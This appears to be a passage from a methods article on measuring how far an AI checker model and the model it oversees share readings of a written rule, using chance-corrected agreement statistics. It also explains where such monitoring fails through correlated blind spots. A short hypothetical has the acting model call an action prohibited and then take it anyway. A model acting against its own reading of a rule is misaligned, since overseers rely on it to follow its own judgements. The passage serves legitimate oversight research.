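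Other differences look more like competing readings. In 36 boundary cases, the client only hinted at the situation that triggers an exception, so a literal reading gave a different verdict from the one the rule's writer intended. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading in about 90% of its verdicts, while the two Gemini models did so in about half.

Han and Kim had no human labels, so they could not tell which verdicts were right or whether Korean readers would have split over the same rules. Claude drafted all the materials, nobody reviewed them before data collection, and two of the six judges were Claude models. The language gap grew to 0.085 without those two judges, so they did not produce it. The assumption that the paired versions are equivalent is less secure. If a counsellor gives no advice, a judge might reasonably answer "not applicable" to a rule about asking questions before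 the first advice, but "met" to a rule against giving advice without having asked. Some of the verdicts may have changed for this reason.

Purushothama et al. kept the rule fixed and varied the question, putting each of the 138 disputes to all 15 models in nine forms, including "yes or no", "no or yes", a negated question, requests to agree or disagree with a statement, and lettered options in both orders. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine forms. In one comparison, the researchers asked Llama 70B whether it agreed that the policyholder was covered, and then whether it agreed that he was not. The share of disputes judged "covered" shifted by 64 percentage points for the base model and by 46 for the version trained to follow instructions.

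The question "do you disagree" produced a verdict at odds with the model's own majority in 1,256 of the 2,070 combinations, compared with 188 for the plain yes-or-no question. The order of the answers also made a difference. When "covered" was option A, 809 verdicts went against the model's majority, compared with 493 when it was option B. Investigators should therefore present the answers in both orders.

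Unanimity across nine forms is a demanding standard, and people might also be confused by a question that asks whether they disagree with a negative statement. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most disruptive forms, answers were unanimous for about a third of the combinations. They also tested older models, none of which was designed to reason before answering. In the clinical-trial study, five GPT-5 judges whose prompts framed one policy in different ways were unanimous on 80.8% of the 552 pairs. But their prompts also contained rationales from other systems, which may have made their verdicts more similar.

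### Random variation and self-agreement

*Self-agreement* is how often a model repeats its verdict when asked again or asked in equivalent words. Han and Kim sent identical requests three times for 36 of the boundary cases and measured self-agreement with Fleiss' kappa. It ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five of the six judges reached at least 0.85. GPT-5.4 nano also changed its verdicts most often between equivalent Korean rules, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 least often, so some of those changes were probably random.

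Random variation hides a shared reading. Suppose that on one case model A answers "prohibited" with probability *p* and model B with probability *q*, independently on each request. Then:

- A and B agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).
- Two answers from A agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².
- Two answers from B agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Subtracting the agreement between the models from the average of their self-agreements leaves a simple result:

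average self-agreement − agreement between A and B = (*p* − *q*)²

Two models with identical tendencies therefore agree only as often as each agrees with itself. If both answer "prohibited" to the delivery case 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of paired requests (0.9² + 0.1²). Each model also agrees with itself 82% of the time, so this figure gives no sign that their readings differ. Without the self-agreement figure, a reader could take 82% as a sign of some difference, so self-agreement has to appear next to every figure for agreement between models. When two models lean in opposite directions, random variation instead makes them agree more often than their usual verdicts would.

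Clifford and colleagues found that different models agreed on the favoured response 72.2% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5% of the time. Variation between runs of a single model can therefore account for most of the disagreement between models. The remaining gap of 8.3 percentage points is still substantial, since by the formula it corresponds to a typical difference between *p* and *q* of about 0.29 (√0.083).

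Taking the majority of several answers removes much of the noise. If two models each answer "prohibited" 90% of the time, their majority verdicts over five requests will agree about 98% of the time. But a deployed checker usually answers once, so researchers should also report agreement between single answers. They should also record the share of "prohibited" answers for each case, because a majority verdict looks the same whether the model split three to two or was unanimous.

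### When both models react to the same wording

A question's wording can also push two models towards the same answer, making them look more alike than they are. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models that Purushothama and colleagues tested each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes. Llama 1B answered "covered" every time and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B did so 131 times. They therefore agreed on 95% of the disputes, but this is hardly evidence that they read insurance policies the same way. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer has perfect self-agreement.

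Each rule therefore needs several equivalent wordings. The furniture shop's rule could also read "Share customer information with outside parties only with consent" or "Without consent, customer information must not go to outside parties". Every wording has to keep the disputed words, because replacing "outside parties" with "other companies" would settle part of the delivery case and create a different rule. Some panel members can judge a sample of contested cases under each wording to check that their verdicts do not change with the wording.

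Investigators can then pair A's verdict under one wording with B's verdict under another. Suppose the models have unrelated readings and would normally agree on 50 of the 100 contested cases, but one wording makes both models give the same answer on 40 of the 100. Under that wording, they agree on those 40 and on about half of the other 60, for a total of about 70. If a second wording has no such effect, agreement between A's verdicts under the first and B's under the second falls back to about 50. Agreement that comes from a shared reading would remain when the wordings differ.

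Sending four wordings five times each to both models takes 40 requests per case, or 4,000 for the 100 contested cases. Sending each wording only once for the 900 clear cases adds 7,200. The total of 11,200 is well below the 51,744 requests that Han and Kim sent.

### One rule at a time or the whole rulebook

A checker often works from many rules. It can give a verdict on each rule or a single verdict under the whole rulebook, and the same model may reach different results with the two methods. Clifford and colleagues studied this with "constitutions" of 30 principles for choosing the better of two chatbot responses. In one procedure, a model read the whole constitution and chose a response. In the other, the model judged the responses under each principle separately, and the response with the most votes won. Across three data sets and six models, the two procedures chose the same response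 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is the 73% that Dong and colleagues cite. It also depends on how each procedure combines the principles, so it is not a rate of agreement between models with different readings of a principle. A list of principles doesn't specify which one prevails in a conflict, so a model that reads the whole list has to decide. When the researchers rewrote unclear principles and filtered out poor ones, agreement between the procedures rose to 78.4%.

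Suppose the furniture shop also has a rule to keep customers informed about their deliveries. Models A and B might both read the privacy rule as prohibiting giving the phone number to the driver, but A might give the delivery rule priority. Given the whole rulebook, they would then disagree even though they read the privacy rule the same way. They could also agree for different reasons, if B permitted sharing the number because it did not classify the driver as an outside party.

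Verdicts on single rules are therefore the better measure of a reading. They may also make models follow a written policy more closely. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* measured how often language models reached the decision required by an explicit policy on missing information. Without the policy, they did so 63% to 70% of the time, and adding it to the prompt made little difference (65% to 68%). Adding verified facts about each condition as well brought the rate to 69% to 72%. Applying the policy to each condition before making the overall decision raised it to between 71% and 81%. If the checker will judge under the whole rulebook when deployed, investigators should also collect verdicts given under the whole rulebook and report them separately.

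### What the acting model does

Model A's actions may suggest a different reading of the rule from the one it gives when asked. A question about consent draws attention to the privacy rule, but a request to arrange a delivery by Friday does not. A might send the phone number without considering the rule, and later answer that sending it was prohibited.

To record A's conduct, investigators can place it in a simulated shop with the instructions and tools it would have in real use, and give it tasks that lead to the contested cases. They log what A sends, to whom, and whether it first asks for consent. If A sends the number, its conduct counts as "permitted". If it withholds the number and cites the rule, or asks the customer first because the rule requires it, its conduct counts as "prohibited". If it never tries to contact the driver, they record no verdict. Whoever classifies the conduct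 should not know A's stated verdicts.

A then receives a description of the action in a separate conversation and gives a verdict in the same format as B. In the same conversation, A might defend what it had just done. Both A's conduct and its verdict need to be recorded several times, since conduct can vary at random as much as verdicts do.

B's verdicts can then be compared with each record. Suppose A states that sending the number is prohibited but sends it anyway. If B also answers "prohibited", it can still catch the action. If B answers "permitted", it will approve the action even though its stated verdict differs from A's.

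## Correcting agreement for chance

Investigators can count how often models A and B reach the same verdict on the same cases, but some matches would occur even if the two models' verdicts were unrelated. For example, two models that permit nearly everything will agree on nearly every case, whatever their reasons. Investigators usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Statisticians have since proposed several alternatives, and these measures can give results as far apart as −0.05 and 0.89 on the same 100 verdicts.

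### From four counts to kappa

Suppose A and B judge a batch of 100 cases under the furniture shop's rule, with these results:

| | B permits | B prohibits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A permits** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **A prohibits** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Add the two cells where the verdicts match and divide by the number of cases. Observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is (45 + 45) / 100 = 0.90.
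2. Read each model's verdict rates from the totals. Here both models prohibit half of the cases.
3. Work out how often the models would agree if each kept its own rates but their verdicts were unrelated. Both would prohibit in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both would permit in another 0.25, so expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.50.
4. Divide the agreement above this level by the most that was possible above it. This gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

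If A prohibits a fraction *p*_A of the cases and B a fraction *p*_B, then in general

*p*ₑ = *p*_A *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B)

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Its lowest possible value is −*p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ), which is −1 when the expected agreement *p*ₑ is one half.

The formula uses only the models' overall rates, so it treats a model that prohibits half of all cases as equally likely to prohibit giving a stranger a customer's address and telling a customer her own delivery date. Kappa therefore corrects for how strict the models are but not for how easy the cases are. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, suppose both models are right on all 900 clear cases, and each prohibits half of the 100 contested ones, with verdicts unrelated to the other's. They agree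 on 950 cases, and kappa is 0.90. Investigators therefore also need a calculation on the contested cases alone, with human-pair agreement as the baseline.

### Why 90% agreement can give a kappa below zero

The first batch contained as many prohibited cases as permitted ones, but a shop's routine correspondence would contain far fewer violations. Suppose that in a second batch both models permit 85 cases, both prohibit 5, and each prohibits 5 that the other permits. They still agree on 90%, but each now permits 90 of the 100 cases. Expected agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

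In a third batch of 100 cases, both models permit 90, they never both prohibit, and each prohibits 5 that the other permits. Each model permits 95 cases, so expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Readers who agree on most cases can get a low kappa if one verdict dominates. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern as a paradox in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) include the second and third sets of counts among their examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. In simulations reported in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became noticeable once the more common verdict exceeded 60%.

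The low values look less strange if we consider only the prohibited cases. In the first batch, each model prohibits 50 cases, and they agree on 45 of them, compared with about 25 expected by chance. In the second, each prohibits 10, and they agree on five, compared with about one expected by chance. In the third, each prohibits five, and they agree on none. The 90% agreement in this last batch comes entirely from cases that both models permit, and nothing in the data suggests that they recognise the same violations.

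The third batch does not show that the models read the rule differently either. Each model prohibited five cases, and if their verdicts were unrelated, they would have an average of only 0.25 prohibited cases in common, so finding none is unremarkable. If they had shared just one, with each model still prohibiting five, kappa would have been 0.16. Investigators should treat a kappa from such a batch as nearly uninformative and collect more cases of the rarer kind.

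Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa is higher for readers whose verdict rates differ. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the readers agree on 60% of cases. When both readers choose "yes" in 60% of cases, kappa is 0.17. When one chooses "yes" in 60% and the other in 30%, kappa is 0.26. Readers with different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement is further above the level expected by chance.

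Both effects are visible in a single formula. Byrt and colleagues, whose proposals Shankar and Bangdiwala review, defined two indices for a table of *N* cases. The prevalence index, PI, is the number of cases both models permit minus the number both prohibit, divided by *N*. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, divided by *N*, which equals the difference between the models' rates. In these terms, kappa becomes

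κ = (2*p*ₒ − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A larger prevalence index (PI) lowers kappa, and a larger bias index (BI) raises it. In the third batch, PI is 0.90 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or −0.05 again.

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) contains a real example. The study used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, and two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored the extractions from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, the experts gave identical scores on 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The published averages fit a table in which 22 summaries got a 5 from both experts, four got a 4 from only one expert, and two got a 4 from only the other. In that table, as in the third batch, the experts never marked down the same summary.

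Piccioli and colleagues treat this as a clear example of the paradox and prefer Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. Under the quadratic weights that *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 94% agreement, so the six disagreements hardly lower the score. The score is reasonable evidence that both experts thought the summaries well written, but not that they would pick out the same bad summary, because the sample contained none that both considered flawed.

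### Other assumptions about chance

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that investigators derive expected agreement from a model of how readers would distribute their verdicts if the agreement of interest were absent. Kappa and its relatives all compare observed with expected agreement in the same way, but they use different models of chance. In the table below, *p* is the average of the two models' prohibition rates.

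| Coefficient | Assumption about chance | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each reader keeps its own rates | *p*_A *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B) |
| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | All readers share the pooled rates | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two verdicts come from the pool without replacement | Slightly below Scott's pi |
| PABAK | Readers choose each option equally often | 1/2 with two options |
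| Gwet's AC1 | Readers guess on only some cases | 2*p*(1 − *p*) |

Scott's pi applies to two readers, and Fleiss' kappa extends the same pooled calculation to any number of readers. With two readers and no missing answers, Krippendorff's alpha exceeds Scott's pi by (1 − π) / (2*N*), where π is the value of Scott's pi and *N* is the number of cases. For 100 cases, the difference is at most 0.01. Alpha is more practical when a model sometimes fails to return a usable verdict, because it can handle missing answers.

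PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 when there are two options, so it is observed agreement on a different scale. With *k* options, expected agreement becomes 1/*k*, as *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) explains in a study comparing an AI judge with human annotators. If investigators add "not applicable" to a two-option answer sheet and neither model ever chooses it, PABAK at 90% agreement therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.85, although no verdict has changed.

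Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes that only guesses can agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recounts his objection that the usual calculation estimates chance from all the verdicts, although readers have reasons for many of them. In his model, two guesses between two options match half the time. He estimates the share of guesses as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 100% if verdicts are evenly split and 19% if 95% of them are the same. The expected agreement is half that share, so it never exceeds 0.5.

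The coefficients for the three batches are below. The counts are, in order, the cases where both models permit, both prohibit, only B prohibits, and only A prohibits.

| Counts | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 5 / 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90 / 0 / 5 / 5 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Scott's pi equals Cohen's kappa in every row, because the two models have the same rates within each batch.

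### Which correction suits two models

The choice between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi matters only when one model is considerably stricter than the other. Scott's pi pools the two models' rates, which raises expected agreement by half the squared difference between the rates. The increase is a negligible 0.005 for a gap of 10 percentage points and 0.045 for a gap of 30 points. Cohen's kappa suits a comparison of two particular models, each with its own strictness. Scott's pi makes more sense when the readers are interchangeable, as are members of a panel or repeated answers from one model.

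The choice between kappa and AC1 can change the conclusion. When two models have the same rates, kappa's expected agreement and AC1's add up to 100%. In the third batch, kappa's is 90.5% and AC1's is 9.5%. Vach and Gerke (2023), whom *Multi-Label Agreement* cites, argue generally that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing an estimate of the same quantity.

If two models each permit 95% of cases and their verdicts are unrelated, they will agree 90.5% of the time on average. Kappa will be 0, which correctly reflects that their verdicts are unrelated. PABAK will be 0.81 and AC1 about 0.90, but these high values are not evidence of a shared reading.

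Llama 1B and Gemma 7B are a real pair of this kind. They agreed on 95% of the insurance disputes because Llama always answered "covered" and Gemma nearly always did. Their PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95, but kappa is 0. When only one reader gives the same verdict every time, kappa is always 0 because observed and expected agreement both equal the rate at which the other reader gives that verdict. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason, on samples where one of two human annotators chose the same answer throughout. If both readers always give the same verdict, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

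Investigators comparing two models need to know whether the models' verdicts are related. Kappa measures this more directly than Bangdiwala's B-statistic does, though it can be very unstable when prohibitions are rare. Much of the literature treats kappa's behaviour on skewed data as a fault to correct. Shankar and Bangdiwala, for example, favour the B-statistic partly because it stays close to observed agreement when one verdict dominates. That preference is sensible if the aim is to show that two clinicians' diagnoses rarely conflict, but for two models, observed agreement is already available, and a second number that closely follows it adds little.

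### Kappa as a probability of copying

A kappa of 0.44 is hard to interpret on its own. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) provides an interpretation through two propositions. The paper compares image-recognition networks with people and applies kappa to whether their answers were right or wrong, but both propositions hold for kappa in general.

Imagine that A gives its verdicts first. On each case, B copies A's verdict with probability *c*. Otherwise B answers independently, with the same verdict rates as A. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa then equals *c*. The proof is short:

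- B's overall rates are the same as A's, because both its copied and its independent verdicts follow those rates. Expected agreement is therefore *p*ₑ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².
- The models agree whenever B copies. When B answers independently, they agree with probability *p*ₑ. So *p*ₒ = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ₑ.
- Subtracting *p*ₑ leaves *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ = *c*(1 − *p*ₑ), and dividing by 1 − *p*ₑ gives κ = *c*.

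In the first batch, B would copy A on 80 cases and match it by chance on half of the other 20, for a total of 90 matches. In the second, B would copy A on about 44 cases and answer the other 56 independently. Since both models permit 90% of the time, they would match by chance on 82% of those 56, or about 46, again for a total of 90. B would therefore copy almost twice as many cases in the first batch as in the second, even though the observed agreement is the same. A negative kappa can't be interpreted as copying.

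The copying probability describes how strongly the two models' verdicts are related, but not the cause. The models judge the cases in separate conversations, and neither receives the other's verdicts. Shared training text or easy cases could produce the same pattern without any copying. The 0.90 from the 1,000 cases above would correspond to copying on 90% of cases, which is exactly the share of clear cases.

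If B's independent verdicts follow different rates from A's, kappa is no longer equal to *c*. Klein and colleagues show that

κ = *c* × *f*, where *f* = (1 − Σ*P*_A²) / (1 − Σ*P*_A*P*_B)

*P*_A and *P*_B are the models' overall rates for a verdict, including the verdicts B copies, and each sum runs over the possible verdicts. *Q* is B's rate for a verdict when it answers independently. Then *P*_B = *cP*_A + (1 − *c*)*Q*, and observed agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*)Σ*P*_A*Q*. Replacing (1 − *c*)*Q* with *P*_B − *cP*_A gives *c* + Σ*P*_A*P*_B − *c*Σ*P*_A². Expected agreement is Σ*P*_A*P*_B, so observed minus expected agreement is *c*(1 − Σ*P*_A²). Dividing this by 1 − Σ*P*_A*P*_B gives the chance-corrected agreement.

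The factor *f* is 1 if A gives each verdict equally often, whatever B's rates are. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing test items that split the reference reader's answers evenly. For the furniture shop, investigators can come close to an even split by writing as many clear violations as clear non-violations, as the worked example does. They have less control over the contested cases, where each model's rates depend on how it reads the rule.

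### When one model is much stricter

Unequal rates also limit how high kappa can go. Suppose A prohibits 50 of 100 cases and B prohibits 80. A permits 50 cases and B permits only 20, so B must prohibit at least 30 of the cases that A permits, and the models can agree on at most 70. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, so kappa cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

In general, observed agreement cannot exceed one minus the difference between the two rates. When agreement reaches that maximum in this example, B prohibits everything A prohibits and 30 more cases. B might read the rule as A does, except that it also counts delivery firms as outside parties. The two readings could be closely related, but kappa would still be only 0.40.

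In this example, the copying probability depends on which model copies from the other. If B copies from A, the factor *f* is 1 and the probability is 0.40. If A copies from B, *f* is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64 and the probability is 0.40 / 0.64, or about 0.63. Both descriptions fit the same table, so anyone reporting a copying probability for models with different rates should always state which model is the reference.

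A ceiling of this kind affected a recent study of privacy policies. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) asked three AI judges from different companies whether a promise in a policy contradicted a practice described elsewhere in it. On 293 pairs of statements from recent policies, the OpenAI judge found a contradiction in 16.4% and the Google judge in 6.5%. Kappa for these two judges was 0.42, and with those rates it could not have exceeded about 0.52. The published figures imply that the Google judge flagged 19 pairs and that the OpenAI judge also flagged 16 of them, more overlap than a kappa of 0.42 alone would suggest.

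Brackin attributes the low kappas to the rarity of contradictions and regards observed agreement as easier to interpret. He also warns that judges from different companies may share biases, which would violate the assumption of independent annotators behind Fleiss' kappa. That is a serious problem for showing that a panel's verdicts are reliable, but investigators studying correlated interpretation want to detect dependence between the judges and use independence only as a baseline.

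Some researchers divide kappa by its ceiling, which would turn 0.42 into about 0.80. This removes the effect of the models' difference in strictness, but that difference may itself come from reading the rule differently. Reporting the ceiling next to the unadjusted kappa is better.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale as "poor" for values of zero or below, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above 0.80. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but considered them a useful guide.

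The labels depend heavily on how common each verdict is. By kappa, agreement is "substantial" in the first batch, "moderate" in the second and "poor" in the third, although the models disagree on ten cases in each. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) found the same with real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should breed. They disagreed on seven, and kappa was 0.18, or "slight". When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures to make the two verdicts about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

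Researchers also apply the Landis and Koch labels to coefficients they were not designed for. *RupeeBias* (2026) reports PABAK without kappa for human checks of translations, and describes the values as "almost perfect". With two options, PABAK enters that band at 90.5% agreement. Two models whose answers were unrelated would agree that often if each permitted 95% of cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

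Even with balanced verdicts and the right coefficient, the labels would not show whether two models are too alike. They come from research in which agreement is desirable, such as studies of two doctors reading the same scan. When one model checks another, high agreement on contested cases may be a problem, and how much agreement should cause concern depends on how often people agree on those cases. If pairs of people agree no more often than coin tosses would, a "slight" kappa of 0.20 between two models may already indicate some correlated interpretation, whereas even a "substantial" kappa may not if people largely agree.

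### What to report

Investigators should publish the full table of four counts, observed agreement, Cohen's kappa, and one coefficient that is less sensitive to skewed rates, each with a confidence interval where possible. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study in which two models labelled research papers, does most of this by reporting observed agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label. The additional coefficient can be either AC1 or PABAK, as long as investigators choose it before seeing the results. PABAK is easier to explain, and a large gap between it and kappa is a sign that the verdicts are skewed or that the models' rates differ. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such additional figures to help interpret kappa, not to replace it.

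Readers can also use the table to calculate agreement separately for each verdict, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in response to the paradoxes. For "prohibited", this is twice the number of cases that both models prohibit, divided by the two models' total number of prohibitions. It is 90% in the first batch, 50% in the second and 0% in the third. For "permitted", it is between 90% and 95% in all three.

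None of the coefficients shows which model is stricter. Suppose again that A prohibits 50 cases, and that B prohibits the same 50 and 30 more. As a checker, B would object to 30 of the 50 actions that A permits. If B instead prohibited only 20 cases, all of which A also prohibits, it would approve every action that A permits. Observed agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.40 both times, so only the four counts distinguish the two checkers.

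## Measuring agreement on the contested cases alone

Even after a correction for chance, agreement over all 1,000 cases in the worked example mostly reflects the 900 clear ones. Researchers must calculate agreement on the contested cases separately to find out whether models A and B share a reading where people disagree. They also need to know how often people agree on those cases, because kappa can be above zero when the models have no more in common than any two people. Kappa can also be zero when both models lean heavily towards one verdict.

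### How 900 clear cases hide the other 100

Suppose A and B agree on 882 of the 900 clear cases, or 98%. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model prohibits half of the cases in every group. On the 100 contested cases, either the models' verdicts are unrelated and they agree on 50, or the models share a reading and agree on 90.

| | Both permit | Both prohibit | Only A prohibits | Only B prohibits |
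|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 441 | 441 | 9 | 9 |
| Contested cases, unrelated verdicts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Contested cases, shared reading | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| All cases, unrelated verdicts | 466 | 466 | 34 | 34 |
| All cases, shared reading | 486 | 486 | 14 | 14 |

Each model prohibits 500 of the 1,000 cases, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 in both scenarios. The overall figures are:

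- **Unrelated verdicts:** observed agreement is (466 + 466) / 1,000 = 93.2%, and kappa is (0.932 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86.
- **Shared reading:** observed agreement is (486 + 486) / 1,000 = 97.2%, and kappa is (0.972 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.94.

Both values count as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Expected agreement is again 0.50 on the contested cases alone, but kappa is (0.50 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0 when the models' verdicts are unrelated and (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 when the models share a reading.

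Because the models' rates are the same in both groups, the overall kappa is a weighted average of the two groups' kappas. The clear cases have a kappa of 0.96 and contribute 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864. The contested cases contribute a tenth of their own kappa, which is 0 in one scenario and 0.08 in the other.

In overall agreement, a small difference on the clear cases can outweigh a large difference on the contested ones. As calculated earlier, a pair of models that agrees on every clear case but gives unrelated verdicts on the contested ones agrees on 95.0% of all cases. Another pair shares a reading but makes more errors, and agrees on 95% of the clear cases and 90% of the contested ones, which is 94.5% overall. Ranking by overall agreement or overall kappa would put the first pair slightly ahead, even though the second agrees far more often on the contested cases.

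### Clear cases in the contested set

The separate calculation depends on sorting the cases correctly. As calculated earlier, a panel of 10 would mark about 152 cases as contested, of which 89 really are contested and 63 are clear. If A and B have unrelated verdicts on the contested cases, they will agree on:

- 0.50 × 89 = 44.5 of the contested cases
- 0.98 × 63 = 61.7 of the clear cases

The models then agree on 106.2 of 152 cases, or 69.9%. Expected agreement is still 50%, so kappa appears to be 0.40 when its true value is 0. In the shared-reading scenario, kappa rises only from 0.80 to 0.87. The difference in kappa between the scenarios therefore shrinks from 0.80 to 0.47, and the error is largest for the pair with no shared reading.

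With a panel of 30, the set would contain about 98 contested cases and 2 clear ones, and the unrelated pair's kappa would be 0.02. Missing some contested cases does less harm. It makes the sample smaller, but it doesn't raise or lower agreement unless the models treat the missed cases differently from the rest.

Investigators who can't use a larger panel can raise the threshold to check whether clear cases have contaminated the sample. If the smaller side must include at least four of the ten people, about 66 contested cases and 12 clear ones qualify. Kappa then falls from 0.40 to 0.14 for the unrelated pair, but only from 0.87 to 0.82 for the pair with a shared reading. If kappa drops sharply as the threshold rises, clear cases probably accounted for much of the original value.

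### When kappa misses a shared lean

Even when the contested cases are identified perfectly, kappa can miss the models' agreement on them, because it removes any agreement that the models' overall rates can explain. Suppose the panel is evenly split on all 100 contested cases, and each model prohibits 90 of them, independently of the other. The models both prohibit 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the cases and both permit 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82%, which is exactly the expected agreement, so kappa is 0.

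Two people drawn at random from the same panel would agree on 50%. The two models favour the same side of a question that divides people evenly. This *shared lean* matters to anyone who hopes the second model will catch what the first missed. If both models permitted 90% of the contested cases instead, kappa would again be 0, but B would approve 90% of the contested actions that A considered permitted, while a member of the panel would object to half of them.

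Kappa removes the models' lean toward one verdict because it calculates expected agreement from how often each model gives each verdict. That is reasonable if these rates are irrelevant to what is being measured, as when two doctors differ in how readily they diagnose a common illness. On contested cases, though, the rates depend partly on how the models read the rule. A model that counts every separate company as an "outside party" will prohibit more often than one that doesn't.

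A lean may also have little to do with the rule's words. It may come from a habit of answering "yes", like Llama 1B's, which investigators can rule out by reversing and rewording the question. It may also come from general caution about personal data, which is harder to rule out. But that hardly matters for a checker, because two models that are cautious in the same cases will still agree more than people do.

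### When kappa counts what everyone shares

Contested cases differ in how evenly the panel splits and in which reading the majority favors. Suppose the panel share is 30% on half of the contested cases and 70% on the other half, and each model answers like a randomly chosen member of the panel. As calculated earlier, two such models agree 58% of the time on a case with a share of 70%, and by symmetry they agree equally often when the share is 30%.

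Over the whole set, each model prohibits 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50% of cases, so expected agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 58%, which gives a kappa of (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.16. Two people on the panel would also get 0.16, and the models have no reading in common beyond what those two people share. The agreement comes from the cases, because most readers find one half of the set somewhat worse than the other.

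### Human-pair agreement and the excess over it

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to replace kappa's expectation with agreement between people. *Human-pair agreement* on a case is the chance that two people drawn at random from the panel give the same verdict. If the panel share is *p*, it equals

*h* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The chance *h* that two readings match is 50% for an even split, 52% for 60/40, 58% for 70/30 and 82% for 90/10. The chance that they conflict is 1 − *h*, or 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of readings on one side of the split. Dong and colleagues base their ambiguity score on this chance of conflict.

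*Excess agreement* is the models' observed agreement on the contested cases minus the average of *h* over the same cases. It can be split into two parts:

excess = (observed − expected) + (expected − human-pair)

The first bracket is the numerator of kappa, and it measures how much the two models' verdicts vary together from case to case. The second bracket is the agreement that the models' rates alone would produce minus the agreement found among people, and it is positive when both models lean toward the same verdict.

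| Contested cases | Observed | Expected | Kappa | Human-pair | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated verdicts, panel evenly split | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Shared reading, panel evenly split | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 40 |
| Shared lean, panel evenly split | 82% | 82% | 0 | 50% | 32 |
| Models answer like panel members, shares of 30% and 70% | 58% | 50% | 0.16 | 58% | 0 |

For the shared lean, the excess of 32 points comes entirely from the second bracket. In the last row, the brackets are +8 and −8 points, so they cancel. Dividing the excess by one minus the average human-pair agreement puts it on kappa's scale and gives 0.80 for the shared reading and 0.64 for the shared lean.

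The excess complements kappa, because the two together distinguish models that tend to agree on individual cases from models that merely lean the same way overall. The excess doesn't show whether the models depart from the panel on the same cases. That requires a measure of shared error suited to disputed answers.

### Independent programs that fail together

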